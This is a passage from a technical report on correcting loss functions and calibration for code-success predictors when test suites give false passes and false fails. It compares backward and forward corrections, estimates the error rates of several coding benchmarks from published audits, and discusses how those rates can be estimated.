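For a fixed report, this is a straight-line function of U, so replacing U with its mean given Y gives the loss on the true label.

### Backward-corrected Brier and log losses

For the Brier loss, L(q, 1) = (1 − q)² and L(q, 0) = q². The correction gives

U(1 − q)² + (1 − U)q² = q² − 2qU + U.

For the report of 0.80 in the opening example, the corrected loss is 0 after a pass and 0.80 after a failure. The average loss is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 for a correct program and 0.20 × 0 + 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 for an incorrect one. These equal the Brier losses for a report of 0.80 computed with the true labels.

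Multiplying the corrected loss by J and rearranging shows how it differs from the ordinary loss on test results:

J × (q² − 2qU + U) = (q − T)² + 2aq − (a + b)q² − a.

The first term on the right is the ordinary loss. The others depend only on the report, and their sum is greatest at q = a/(a + b), the crossover point towards which test errors pull every prediction. The correction therefore penalizes reports near 0.80 most and pushes them away from that point. Liu and Helmbold (2019), in *Online Learning Using Only Peer Prediction*, derive the version for labels with the same error rate e in both directions. In that version, the added term is 2eq(1 − q), which is largest at q = 1/2.

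The corrected log loss is

−U ln q − (1 − U) ln(1 − q).

The table shows how it and the corrected Brier loss behave as the report rises, using the example rates.

| Report q | Brier, pass | Brier, failure | Log, pass | Log, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.80 | 0.000 | 0.800 | 0.131 | 1.979 |
| 0.99 | −0.065 | 1.241 | −0.296 | 5.831 |
| 0.999999 | −0.067 | 1.267 | −0.921 | 17.500 |

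Both corrected losses can be negative, because the subtracted term can exceed the added one. The corrected Brier loss never falls below −b/J = −0.067 after a pass or −a/J = −0.267 after a failure, but the corrected log loss has no lower bound. After a pass, U is above 1, so 1 − U is negative and multiplies the loss for an incorrect program. That loss grows without limit as q approaches 1, so the corrected loss falls without limit. After a failure, the same thing happens as q approaches 0, but four times as fast, because a is four times b.

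With unlimited data, this would do no harm. If a program might fail, a report near 1 risks a positive loss that outweighs the negative loss from a pass, and the expected loss is still lowest at q = p. But a training set contains only one result for each program, and a large network may be able to distinguish every program in it. Such a network can keep lowering its training loss indefinitely by moving its reports closer to 1 for the programs that passed and closer to 0 for the rest.

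Sharing reports between programs does not always prevent this. Suppose ten programs look identical to the model and each has a 90% chance of being correct. All ten pass about 26% of the time. When they do, their average U is 1.067, and the corrected log loss again has no minimum.

The corrected log loss has this defect even though it is convex in the network's raw score z, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere. If the network computes q by passing z through the logistic function, the loss equals ln(1 + eᶻ) − Uz, and its slope is q − U. Natarajan and colleagues prove that the corrected squared and logistic losses are convex, which makes them convenient for simple models. But after a pass the slope is q − 1.067, which is negative for every possible report, so training never stops pushing z up.

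The log loss also falls outside their theorem on unbiasedness, which covers bounded losses. The corrected log loss is still unbiased for any q strictly between 0 and 1. At q = 1, the corrected loss is minus infinity for a pass and plus infinity for a failure, so the average is undefined for a program that might do either. A developer using backward correction with the log loss can restrict reports to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99, which keeps the loss finite but rules out the most confident predictions.

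### The price of dividing by J

The corrected label has the right mean but varies more than the true label. The variance of T is b(1 − b) for correct programs and a(1 − a) for incorrect ones. Dividing T − a by J divides the variance by J², so

Var(U given Y = 1) = b(1 − b)/J² and Var(U given Y = 0) = a(1 − a)/J².

The next table keeps b at 0.05 and makes the suite thinner, so that more and more incorrect programs pass.

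| a | J | U after a pass | U after a failure | Variance, correct programs | Variance, incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.75 | 1.07 | −0.27 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.11 | −1.11 | 0.23 | 1.23 |
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 1.33 | −5.33 | 2.11 | 7.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.00 | −18.00 | 19.00 | 36.00 |

On the thinnest suite, most programs pass whether or not they are correct, so nearly all the information comes from failures, and each failure has to count for −18 for the average score to be correct. Suppose 60% of the programs in a large set are correct, and a developer wants to estimate that share. With the example suite, an equally precise estimate takes about 1.7 times as many programs as with true labels. With the thinnest suite, where a = 0.90, it takes about 108 times as many as with true labels.

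Liu and Chen (2018) calculate the variance of a corrected score in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*. This variance also has J² in the denominator and is proportional to the square of L(q, 1) − L(q, 0). The corrected Brier loss can be written as q² + U(1 − 2q), so at q = 0.5 it is 0.25 whatever the test result, and its variance is zero. The gradient used in training is still noisy there, because the slope of the loss is 2(q − U), whose variance is four times that of U for every q.

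The extra noise slows learning. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015), which presents an early version of their theory, bounds how far a model trained on n corrected labels can fall short of the best available one. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does with true labels, but it is multiplied by the largest value the corrected loss can take. For the Brier loss, that value is 1 with true labels, 1.27 with the example suite and 19 with the thin suite (a = 0.90). To get the same guarantee as with true labels, a developer would need 1.6 times as many programs with the example suite and 361 times as many with the thin suite.

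They use the bound to decide which data to buy first, choosing the source with the lowest price multiplied by the square of its largest corrected loss. Take a thorough suite with a = 0.02 and a thin one with a = 0.38, both with b = 0.05. The squared losses are 1.11 and 2.78, so by this rule a result from the thorough suite is worth up to 2.5 times the price of one from the thin suite. Because the rule relies on an upper bound for a worst case, the true ratio for a given model could be quite different.

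No method can avoid this drawback entirely, because every method has only the test results to learn from. If two programs' chances of being correct differ by 0.10, their chances of passing differ by only 0.10 × J. Van Rooyen and Williamson use the same shrinkage to derive lower bounds that apply to every learning method.

### Forward correction

Forward correction starts from the straight line that turns a chance of being correct into a chance of passing. The model reports q, the developer computes a + Jq, and the loss compares this number with T. The forward-corrected Brier loss is

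(a + Jq − T)²,

and the forward-corrected log loss is −ln(a + Jq) after a pass and −ln(1 − a − Jq) after a failure.

The best report is p. A strictly proper loss has its lowest expected value only when the number it scores equals the true chance of passing, t. Here the loss scores a + Jq, so the best report q satisfies a + Jq = t. Since t = a + Jp and J is not zero, q = p. This proof holds for any strictly proper loss. Patrini and colleagues prove the same result for any number of classes.

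The loss is always finite if a and b are both above zero, and computing it doesn't require inverting a matrix. Reports between 0 and 1 become probabilities of passing between 0.20 and 0.95. The largest log loss is −ln 0.05 = 3.00, for a report of 1 on a program that fails, and the smallest is −ln 0.95 = 0.05, for the same report on a program that passes. A model can therefore report 0 without risking an infinite loss if the program passes, a risk it would face under the uncorrected log loss.

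Losses that developers choose for other reasons can include the same conversion. *Label Noise* (Toner and Storkey, 2023) shows that two popular robust losses, generalised cross-entropy and symmetric cross-entropy, are proper losses applied to a transformed prediction, where the transformation is a curve instead of a straight line. A developer who chooses one of these losses therefore implicitly assumes a particular relation between p and t, which may not hold for the test suite.

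### Why the two Brier corrections agree

Factoring J out of the forward-corrected Brier loss gives

(a + Jq − T)² = J²(q − U)².

The backward-corrected loss is q² − 2qU + U = (q − U)² + U − U². The last two terms do not depend on the report q, so the forward loss is J² times the backward loss, apart from terms that the model cannot influence. In the running example, J² is 0.5625.

A model that minimises one corrected loss therefore also minimises the other, on any training set, however small, and with any network. Switching between them changes only the size of the training steps, which the learning rate can offset, and how much the loss counts relative to any terms added to it, such as a penalty on large weights or a reward for solving the task.

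The equivalence holds only when all programs share the same pair of error rates. Suppose half the programs are tested with the thorough suites, where a = 0.02, and half with the thin ones, where a = 0.38, and the developer knows which is which. The forward loss multiplies each program's (q − U)² by the J² of its own suite, which is 0.865 for the thorough suites and 0.325 for the thin ones. A program on a thin suite therefore counts 38% as much as one on a thorough suite, whereas the backward loss counts them equally.

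A model that can give each program its own report ends up reporting p under either correction. The weights matter when it has to give the same report to programs with different chances of being correct. For example, half the programs might have thorough test suites and a 90% chance of being correct, while the other half have thin suites and a 50% chance. If the model must give them all the same report, backward correction leads to 0.70, the overall share of correct programs, and forward correction leads to 0.79.

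Still, there is a good reason to give noisy tasks less weight. If p is 0.6 on both kinds of suite, the variance of U is 0.28 on the thorough ones and 0.62 on the thin ones, so results from the thin suites are less reliable guides to p. The forward loss makes the model less sensitive to chance variation in the results, while the backward loss keeps it closer to the true mix of tasks. A developer can get either property from either method by dividing each forward loss by its own J² or multiplying each backward loss by it.

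### Why the log corrections differ

All four corrected losses push the report towards U, and they differ only in how hard they push. Writing r for the converted report a + Jq, their slopes with respect to q are:

| Corrected loss | Slope with respect to q |
|---|---|
| Backward Brier | 2(q − U) |
| Forward Brier | 2J²(q − U) |
| Backward log | (q − U) / (q(1 − q)) |
| Forward log | J²(q − U) / (r(1 − r)) |

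The ratio between the two Brier slopes is J² for every report. The ratio between the two log slopes changes with q, so no constant factor turns one log loss into the other. At q = 0.5, backward correction multiplies q − U by 4 and forward correction multiplies it by 2.3. At q = 0.01, the multipliers are 101 and 3.4. Both log losses have their lowest expected value at q = p, but a model that can't report p exactly for every program will generally learn different reports under each loss.

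The forward weights are statistically justified because the forward log loss divides by the variance of U, which is r(1 − r)/J² for a program that passes with probability r. Minimising this loss is maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the reports that make the observed test results most probable given the known error rates. When those rates differ between tasks, the loss gives more weight to results from better test suites.

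Forward correction is weakest on reports that are confident and wrong. Suppose a network reports 0.01 for a program that is certainly correct. The average slope with respect to the raw score is −0.99 for the backward log loss but only about −0.03 for the forward log loss. The forward loss converts a report of 0.01 into a 21% chance of passing, so a pass is only mildly surprising and changes the report little. A network that starts out confidently wrong could therefore take much longer to recover with the forward loss.

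### What happened in experiments

Patrini and colleagues compared the two corrections on image and text classifiers trained with the log loss. They changed some training labels at chosen rates, then measured accuracy on test sets with unchanged labels. The table shows results at the highest noise level in their comparison of losses, where they changed labels from particular classes to similar ones.

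| Data | Classes | No correction | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 2 | 58.1% | 82.1% | 80.9% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 53.0% | 93.0% | 97.3% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 57.6% | 75.2% | 84.5% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 100 | 17.1% | 36.8% | 68.4% |

Both corrections helped a lot, and forward correction was usually better. At a lower noise level on CIFAR-100, however, backward correction lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 53.8%, while forward correction raised it to 68.1%. Patrini and colleagues argue that the gap between the methods cannot be statistical, since both have the right optimum with unlimited data. They suggest that the cause may be numerical problems from inverting the matrix, or the way the correction changes the shape of the loss during training.

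Another plausible cause is that the backward log loss has no lower bound, because these networks were large enough to memorise labels. The film reviews are the closest match to test results. They have two classes, and the noise flipped 5% of the labels in one direction and 40% in the other, so J was 0.55. Backward correction was slightly more accurate than forward correction with one network on these reviews, but less accurate with another (83.6% against 84.7%). The two methods may therefore perform about equally well when there are only two classes. All these figures measure accuracy at picking the right class. They do not show whether the probabilities were calibrated to the true labels, as a success prediction requires.

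Forward correction also does not stop a network from memorising noisy labels. Toner and Storkey consider a case with two classes in which 40% of labels are wrong and the input fully determines the true class. A model that has learned the true classes, but not which labels are wrong, has an average forward log loss of 0.673. A model that has memorised the noisy labels has a lower loss of 0.511. This is the lowest possible training loss with the correction, compared with zero without it.

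The same calculation for the 1,000 programs in the running example gives 0.32 for a predictor that identifies every correct program and 0.11 for one that has memorised the test results. A training loss well below 0.32 would therefore suggest memorisation. The backward Brier loss is simpler to check. The Brier loss on true labels cannot be negative, so a clearly negative average on the training set means the model has fitted the tests' errors. A model that has memorised all 1,000 results has an average of −0.14.

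Toner and Storkey propose keeping the training loss from falling below a lower bound B. They minimise the absolute difference between a batch's average loss and B, so once the loss drops below B, further training pushes it back up. In their experiments, this made several losses much more robust. They calculate B from the noise rate, assuming that the input determines the true class. A success predictor's input often leaves the outcome uncertain, and B is then too low to give full protection. If nothing in the input separates the 1,000 programs, the best achievable loss is 0.65, so a bound of 0.32 still allows a lot of memorising.

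### Proper under noise, or unbiased as well

A corrected score can meet either of two standards. It is proper under noise if its expected value on test results is best when the model reports p. It is an unbiased estimate of the clean score if, for every report and either true state, its average over the noise equals the score on the true label. An unbiased estimate of a strictly proper score is always strictly proper under noise, but a score that is strictly proper under noise need not be an unbiased estimate of the clean score. Patrini and colleagues call forward correction's guarantee the weaker one because it concerns only the minimum of the expected loss.

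Putting the corrected label U into the ordinary Brier formula gives the squared error (q − U)². Its expected value is lowest at q = p, but its average exceeds the clean Brier loss by the variance of U, which is 0.08 for correct programs and 0.28 for incorrect ones. The backward-corrected loss differs only in having U in place of the U² term, which removes this excess.

Liu and Chen draw the same distinction in work on paying people for forecasts when the truth is unavailable. They define a surrogate scoring rule as a score on noisy outcomes whose expected value is a strictly increasing function of the expected value of some strictly proper score on true outcomes. In their main example, the backward correction, the two expected values are equal, so the score is also unbiased. They contrast it with earlier work that puts an unbiased estimate of the outcome into a proper score, as (q − U)² does.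 Their definition requires only that J is not zero, so a test suite with a negative J could also work if the developer knows the error rates.

The forward log loss differs more from the clean score. For a program with an even chance of being correct, the average clean log loss is 0.780 whether the report is 0.3 or 0.7. On the example suite, the average forward log loss is 0.727 for a report of 0.3 and 0.734 for a report of 0.7. Both losses are lowest at a report of 0.5, but they order the other reports differently, so they can rank two imperfect models differently.

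For training, the score only needs to be proper under noise. Unbiasedness matters when the score's value itself is used, for instance to compare a model with a baseline or with results from another test suite. Suppose every program has a 60% chance of being correct and a predictor always reports 0.60. Its Brier loss on true labels is 0.240. The table gives its expected loss on three test suites and the number of programs needed to reduce the standard error of the backward-corrected average to 0.01.

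| Suite | Uncorrected | Forward | Backward | Programs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 96 |
| a = 0.20, b = 0.05 | 0.230 | 0.228 | 0.240 | 162 |
| a = 0.90, b = 0.05 | 0.174 | 0.065 | 0.240 | 10,416 |

Every row uses the same predictor, but its uncorrected and forward losses are lowest on the worst suite, because nearly every program passes there and the test results are easy to predict. Only the backward-corrected loss stays at 0.240, and measuring it that precisely on the worst suite takes more than ten thousand programs.

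### Weather forecasts scored against faulty observations

Meteorologists have the same problem when they check forecasts. A tornado over empty country may go unrecorded, so a correct forecast can count as wrong. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, identifies two faults in scoring forecasts against imperfect records with an ordinary proper score. The score favours good forecasts of the observations over good forecasts of the truth, and it varies with the quality of the observations. A change in that quality over time can therefore hide a real change in the forecasts. Forward correction fixes only the first fault, as shown by the same predictor's scores of 0.228 and 0.065.

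Ferro's solution is a class of error-corrected scores that fix both problems. Naveau and Bessac (2018) state the condition that defines these scores in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*. Given the truth, the average of the corrected score over possible observations must equal the original score on the truth. For a yes-or-no event, this condition is the pair of equations at the start of this section. They have one solution, so the error-corrected Brier score is again q² − 2qU + U. Ferro gives a general method for categorical outcomes and applies the approach to forecasts of tornadoes and aircraft icing.

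The idea has spread slowly among forecasters. Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, still name Ferro's paper as one of the few to deal with errors in the data used to check forecasts.

Naveau and Bessac also propose a lower-variance alternative, which averages the original score over the possible truths given the observation, instead of requiring the right average over observations given the truth. On the example suite, this means replacing U with the soft labels from the previous section, 0.88 after a pass and 0.09 after a failure. Because these labels lie between 0 and 1, the log loss is well behaved. For a constant report, the score's variance is about a third of its variance with U. Naveau and Bessac prove that the alternative score's mean equals the clean score for any fixed forecast.

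Unlike a fixed forecast, a success predictor's reports vary from program to program and should track whether each program is correct. Suppose it reports 1 for every correct program and 0 for every incorrect one. Its Brier loss on true labels and its average backward-corrected loss are both zero. Its alternative score is 0.195, because that score treats every passing program as 88% likely to be correct, including incorrect ones for which the predictor reported 0. To remove this bias, the developer would have to replace 0.88 and 0.09 with probabilities based on everything the predictor observes, and calculating those requires p, the number the model is learning to report.

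## False-pass and false-fail rates measured in code test suites

The corrections require known values of a and b. Researchers have audited many coding benchmarks, but few publish these two rates. Most publish a similar-looking figure that produces a wrong correction if used in place of a or b.

### Four quantities with similar names

Audits of test suites report four quantities. The last column gives the value of each for the earlier example of 600 correct and 400 incorrect programs.

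| Quantity | What the auditor divides | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| False-pass rate, a | Incorrect programs that pass, by all incorrect programs | 80/400 = 20% |
| False-fail rate, b | Correct programs that fail, by all correct programs | 30/600 = 5% |
| Wrong share among passes | Incorrect programs that pass, by all programs that pass | 80/650 = 12% |
| Share of tasks with a defective suite | Tasks whose tests give at least one wrong result, by all tasks | Depends on how the 110 errors are spread over tasks |

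The corrections use only a and b. Researchers use "false-positive rate" for three of the four quantities, so the phrase alone does not identify either one. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a, the share of incorrect programs that pass. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) uses it for the share of passing programs that are wrong. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests code for security holes and counts an alarm as a positive, so its false-positive rate is b, the share of secure programs that fail.

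The share of defective tasks is weak evidence about either rate. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, ran the tests of CodeContests, a collection of programming-competition problems, on solutions that the collection lists as correct. Some of these solutions failed on 35 of the 122 problems. Suppose every problem has the same number of correct solutions. If 1% of the correct solutions fail on each of those 35 problems, the false-fail rate b is 0.3% overall, and if half of them fail, b is 14%.

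### Converting SWE-bench Verified scores

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks from real Python projects. An agent submits a patch (a set of code changes), and the project's tests determine whether it passes. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened these tests and re-ran the passing patches of the 30 highest-ranked agents. One task is about how Django, a web framework, hands a database password to another program. The original test tries only a text password, and 25 patches passed it although they do not handle a password that is a number.

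Under the stronger tests, the top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. Of its 394 patches that passed the original tests, 83 failed the new ones. If the new verdicts are all right and the original tests never fail a correct patch (b = 0), then 83 of the 394 passes are wrong, or about 21%. The false-pass rate is the share of incorrect patches that passed the original tests. The incorrect patches are these 83 plus the 106 that failed from the start, so the rate is 83/189, or about 44%.

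With b = 0, a pass rate of 78.8% corresponds to a correct share of (0.788 − a)/(1 − a). Using the false-pass rate, 0.44, for a gives the correct value of 62%. Using the wrong share among passes, 0.21, gives 73%, which leaves much of the error in place.

In general, if a fraction r of programs pass and a fraction w of the passes are wrong, then with b = 0

a = wr/(1 − (1 − w)r).

The false-pass rate depends heavily on the pass rate. For an agent that passes 20% of tasks, a wrong share of 21% would mean a false-pass rate of only 5%, because the tests would have rejected most of its many incorrect patches. The next table applies the formula to the two agents with the highest original scores and to all 30 combined. The 30 agents made 15,000 attempts, of which 11,041 passed the original tests and 8,857 also passed the new ones.

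| Agent | Original score | New score | Wrong share among passes | False-pass rate if b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 21% | 44% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 16% | 35% |
| All 30 agents | 73.6% | 59.0% | 20% | 36% |

The tests are the same in every row, so *a* depends on the programs being tested as well as on the suite. However, each agent has fewer than 200 incorrect patches, so chance could explain part of the difference between 44% and 35%.

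Both assumptions behind these figures are open to doubt. GPT-5 wrote the stronger tests, and when Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand, they found 53 whose new tests required details of the reference fix and so could reject other valid patches. They call this share of tasks (10.6%) a false-negative rate, although it doesn't measure how often valid patches are rejected. They repaired those tests before computing the results above. Leaving out all rejections on the 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683 and the false-pass rate for all 30 agents from 36% to 30%.

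A weaker reference gives a much lower false-pass rate. UTBoost, an earlier tool for adding tests, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, which would put the rate below 3% if its verdicts were taken as the truth. Yu and colleagues sorted 100 of their rejected patches by type of error and found mostly logic errors (47) and incomplete fixes (35). Most rejections were therefore probably right, although the sorting was meant to classify errors, not to find mistaken rejections.

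The assumption that b = 0 has no evidence behind it, because Yu and colleagues re-ran only patches that had passed. Any correct patches among the top agent's 106 failures would change both rates:

| Correct share of the 106 failures | a | b | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% | 0% | 0.56 |
| 20% | 49% | 6% | 0.44 |
| 50% | 61% | 15% | 0.24 |

Assuming b = 0 therefore makes a look too low as well, since the calculation counts every failing patch as incorrect.

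### Repaired programs on LeetCode

The share of passing programs that are wrong can be much smaller when models repair code instead of writing it. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* gives models programs with planted bugs to fix. It submitted 216 patches from nine models to the official judge of LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. All 216 had passed the benchmark's tests but differed from the reference solution. The judge's full hidden test suites rejected 4 of them, or 1.85% (95% interval about 0.7% to 4.7%). Experts who checked another 100 passing patches against the task descriptions found no errors.

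The nine models passed 72% of the benchmark's tasks on average. With 1.85% of passing patches wrong, and assuming that no correct patch failed (b = 0), the false-pass rate a is roughly 4.5%. The true rate could easily differ, because the 72% also covers tasks from a different source and the sample left out patches identical to the reference.

This rate should not be applied to programs that a model writes from scratch, because a repair starts from nearly correct code and has fewer ways to go wrong. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* cites a sample of 101 newly written programs in which 6.5% were wrong. They were written for LiveCodeBench, the source of the LeetCode problems.

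### Audits that start from labelled programs

An auditor who has programs labelled correct and incorrect can measure a and b directly. Chambon and colleagues did this with human submissions to competition problems from CodeContests. The original tests passed 8.27% of the incorrect submissions, averaged over 257 problems with equal weight. Adding generated tests lowered this false-pass rate to 2.11%.

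A few suites had false-pass rates far above the average. Before the new tests, the median problem passed 0.60% of incorrect submissions, but one problem passed 71% of its 7,627. The median fell to zero afterwards. The original tests failed 0.01% of the correct submissions, but this rate cannot be used as b because the researchers had already discarded submissions that were labelled correct but failed those tests.

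Selection is a greater problem for *AetherCode*, which reports that its tests pass every correct solution and fail every incorrect one in its collection of over 30,000. This would make a and b both zero, but 67 programming experts wrote tests specifically to make the collected incorrect solutions fail, so the result resembles a model's accuracy on its own training data. Each problem also needs only 20 incorrect and 5 correct solutions. Even if none of these had been used to write the tests, failing all 20 would be compatible with a false-pass rate of up to 14%, and passing all 5 with a false-fail rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence.

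Wang and colleagues provide the best pair of rates, although only for security. Two language models wrote 2,450 programs for 347 tasks, and all of them passed their functional tests. The researchers then ran two suites of security tests on each program. Human developers had written one suite alongside the fix for a real vulnerability, and a language model had generated the other. The two suites gave the same result for 2,271 programs, and the researchers accepted that result as correct. For the other 179, they ran an attack against each program and checked the results by hand. In total, they classified 635 programs as secure and 1,815 as vulnerable.

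| Security tests | Vulnerable programs that pass, a | Secure programs that fail, b | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 1.7% | 16.7% | 0.82 |
| Synthesized | 1.4% | 2.8% | 0.96 |

The human-written tests gave about 106 false fails and 30 false passes, the reverse of the pattern in the running example. The crossover a/(a + b) is 0.09, so a model trained on their results would underestimate the chance that a program is secure whenever that chance is above 9%. On 33 of the 183 tasks with at least one secure program, these tests failed every secure program.

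The labels probably make both suites look better than they are, because the method treats every shared verdict as correct. All the measured errors therefore come from the 179 disputed programs, with 136 wrong verdicts from the human-written tests and 43 from the synthesized ones. Shared mistakes are plausible because both suites target the same past vulnerability. If both had wrongly failed 23 secure programs, about 1% of the shared verdicts, b would be 19.6% for the human-written tests and 6.2% for the synthesized ones, more than double the current estimate for the synthesized tests.

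### Stricter tests also make mistakes

Adding tests to a suite can only lower the false-pass rate a and raise the false-fail rate b, because each new test gives a program another chance to fail. Chambon and colleagues' generated tests lowered the mean pass rate from 8.27% to 2.11% for incorrect submissions, but also from 99.99% to 89.98% for submissions labelled correct. If the labels are right, b rose to 10% and J fell from 0.92 to 0.88, so the stricter suite separated correct from incorrect programs less well.

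Some of those labels were wrong. On one problem, the new tests caught 26 false passes and failed three submissions labeled correct, and a manual check confirmed the new verdicts. On other problems, the generated inputs broke the rules or were so large that correct programs ran out of time. On 20 of the 257 problems, the pass rate of correct submissions fell by more than 50 percentage points. The researchers therefore removed bad tests before training and kept a problem only if fewer than 5% of its known incorrect submissions still passed and no more than 25% of its correct ones stopped passing.

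CodeContests had gone through a similar process. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced the collection, describes making extra tests by altering existing inputs and keeping those on which 30 correct solutions gave the same output. Tests that pass this filter can still reject a correct solution if the problem allows several valid answers and the solution gives a different one. *Large Language Monkeys* gives this as one reason that correct solutions failed.

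### The preregistered MBPP study

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) checked how often a stricter suite is right when it contradicts a weaker one. The study uses MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. A program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones is an apparent false pass. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, fixing the design and criteria in writing before collecting the data.

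For the experiment, Zhang trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning on 250 exercises. The reward was based on the original tests in one arm and on only the extra tests in the other. Everything else was the same, including the exercises, the 400 training steps and the five random seeds. Zhang then repeated the experiment with two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

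Zhang's first two attempts to check a sample of apparent false passes failed. In the first sample, of 24, eight verdicts depended on peculiarities of the tests. In the second, 20 programs were labelled wrong, and later evidence overturned six of those labels. Zhang then audited all 2,821 apparent false passes that had earned a reward in the first model's runs, using written rules that a human adjudicator signed.

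The audit verified 1,342 of them, or 47.57%, as wrong code, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. For most of the rest, the problem was in the checking. The extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the exercise does not allow, required an arbitrary convention, or hit time and memory limits. The verified share was 68.84% under the first set of rules and 59.91% under a later one. It fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests, and further checking might lower it again.

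The figures for the other two models were 45.37% and 62.78%, but Zhang examined the second of these less thoroughly. Zhang also classes this part of the study as exploratory, unlike the preregistered comparisons. Counting every exercise equally raises the verified share for the first model from 48% to 81%, so a limited number of exercises with faulty extra tests must account for many of the mistaken rejections.

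This considerably changes the estimate of the false-pass rate, a. Zhang's figures imply that about 61% of the programs in the first arm passed the original tests and 50% passed both sets. If every program that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones was wrong, a is 0.107/0.500, or 21%. If only 47.57% of them were wrong, a is 11%. Both calculations assume that the original tests never failed a correct program (b = 0), which the study did not measure.

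After 400 steps, the models rewarded by the extra tests passed 0.20 percentage points more of the held-out exercises than those rewarded by the original tests (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74). The upper bound is well below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. Both groups improved on the untrained model. The share of rewards going to apparent false passes did not grow, nor did it grow in 800-step runs with the other two models, though the evidence was weak for Llama. Untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, so the faulty rewards seem to have gone to existing errors without teaching new ones.

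The experiment used small models and short training runs, and it could not reliably detect differences below 1.5 points. Zhang also scored the held-out exercises with the extra tests, whose faults the audit had exposed. The result concerns the ability to write code, not the ability to predict success. The arm trained with the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more training reward than the other arm, although the two performed almost the same on the held-out exercises. A model that learned its chance of success from the original test results would therefore learn the inflated pass rate.

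A possible alternative to adding more tests is to use a language model that reads the code as the reference. In a separate exploratory study, Zhang asked models to tell verified wrong passes from genuine ones without running the programs. On programs by the small models, GPT-5.6 reached an AUROC of about 0.96 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 0.89. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's AUROC was only 0.62 on programs it had written itself. MiMo-v2.5-Pro did about as badly on those programs, so the difficulty seems to come from the programs rather than from a model's bias towards its own code. A model that judges a weak model's errors well could therefore be a poor reference for a strong model's errors.

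### Usable rates and missing ones

The main gap in the evidence is false-fail rates, which have hardly been measured outside security tests. Auditors have mostly wanted to know whether benchmark scores are too high, which they can find out by re-checking the programs that passed. Measuring the false-fail rate b also requires checking the programs that failed.

The unmeasured false-fail rate, b, can matter as much as the measured false-pass rate, a. Suppose a test-calibrated model outputs 0.85 on MBPP exercises and a is 0.11. The conversion (q − a)/J gives an 83% chance of being correct if b = 0, but 94% if b = 0.10. A developer could narrow this range by having someone review a random sample of failing programs. Statistical methods that estimate the rates without a trusted reference need further assumptions.

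The table lists the best available values. They may not hold for a different model, and each is an average over tasks whose test suites can differ widely.

| Tests and programs | False-pass rate, a | False-fail rate, b | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, patches by 30 agents | 30–36% | Missing | Assumes b = 0 and trusts the stronger tests |
| MBPP, programs by a small model during training | About 11% | Missing | Assumes b = 0 and counts unverified false passes as correct |
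| LeetCode problems, repaired programs | About 5% | Missing | Rests on four rejections and an approximate pass rate |
| CodeContests, original tests, human submissions | 8.3% | Missing | Correct submissions were selected for passing |
| CodeContests, with unfiltered generated tests | 2.1% | Up to 10% on the selected submissions | Some failing submissions were in fact wrong |
| Competition problems with expert-written tests | Missing for new programs | Missing for new programs | Both rates are zero only on solutions used to build the tests |
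| Human-written security tests | 1.7% | 16.7% | Covers security only and trusts shared verdicts |
| Synthesized security tests | 1.4% | 2.8% | Covers security only and trusts shared verdicts |

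## Estimating the error rates when true correctness is unknown

Published error rates are incomplete, so a developer who wants to correct for test errors usually has to estimate a and b. Running the suite on more programs is not enough, because very different error rates can produce the same pass rate.

### One pass rate, many explanations

Let r be the share of programs that pass and s the share that are correct. Averaging t = a + Jp over all the programs gives

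r = a + Js,

which is one equation with three unknowns. Every row of this table produces the 650 passes of the running example.

| a | b | Correct programs | Correct ones that pass | Incorrect ones that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 600 | 570 | 80 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 500 | 400 | 250 |
| 0.20 | 0.35 | 1,000 | 650 | 0 |

A pass rate of 65% could even mean that no program is correct and a is 0.65. If J is positive, r lies between a and 1 − b, so this pass rate rules out only values of a above 0.65 and values of b above 0.35.

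Comparing the pass rate with a model's predictions does not identify the error rates either. Hanada and Futami give an example in which predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the pass rate rises with them from 35% to 65%. The share of correct programs rises from 25% to 75% if both error rates are 0.20, and from 31% to 69% if both are 0.10. These two explanations fit the test results equally well at every prediction, but the average gap between the predictions and the true share of correct programs is 12.5 percentage points under the first and 15.6 under the second.

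### The correct share when the rates are known

If a and b are known, rearranging the equation gives the share of correct programs:

s = (r − a)/J.

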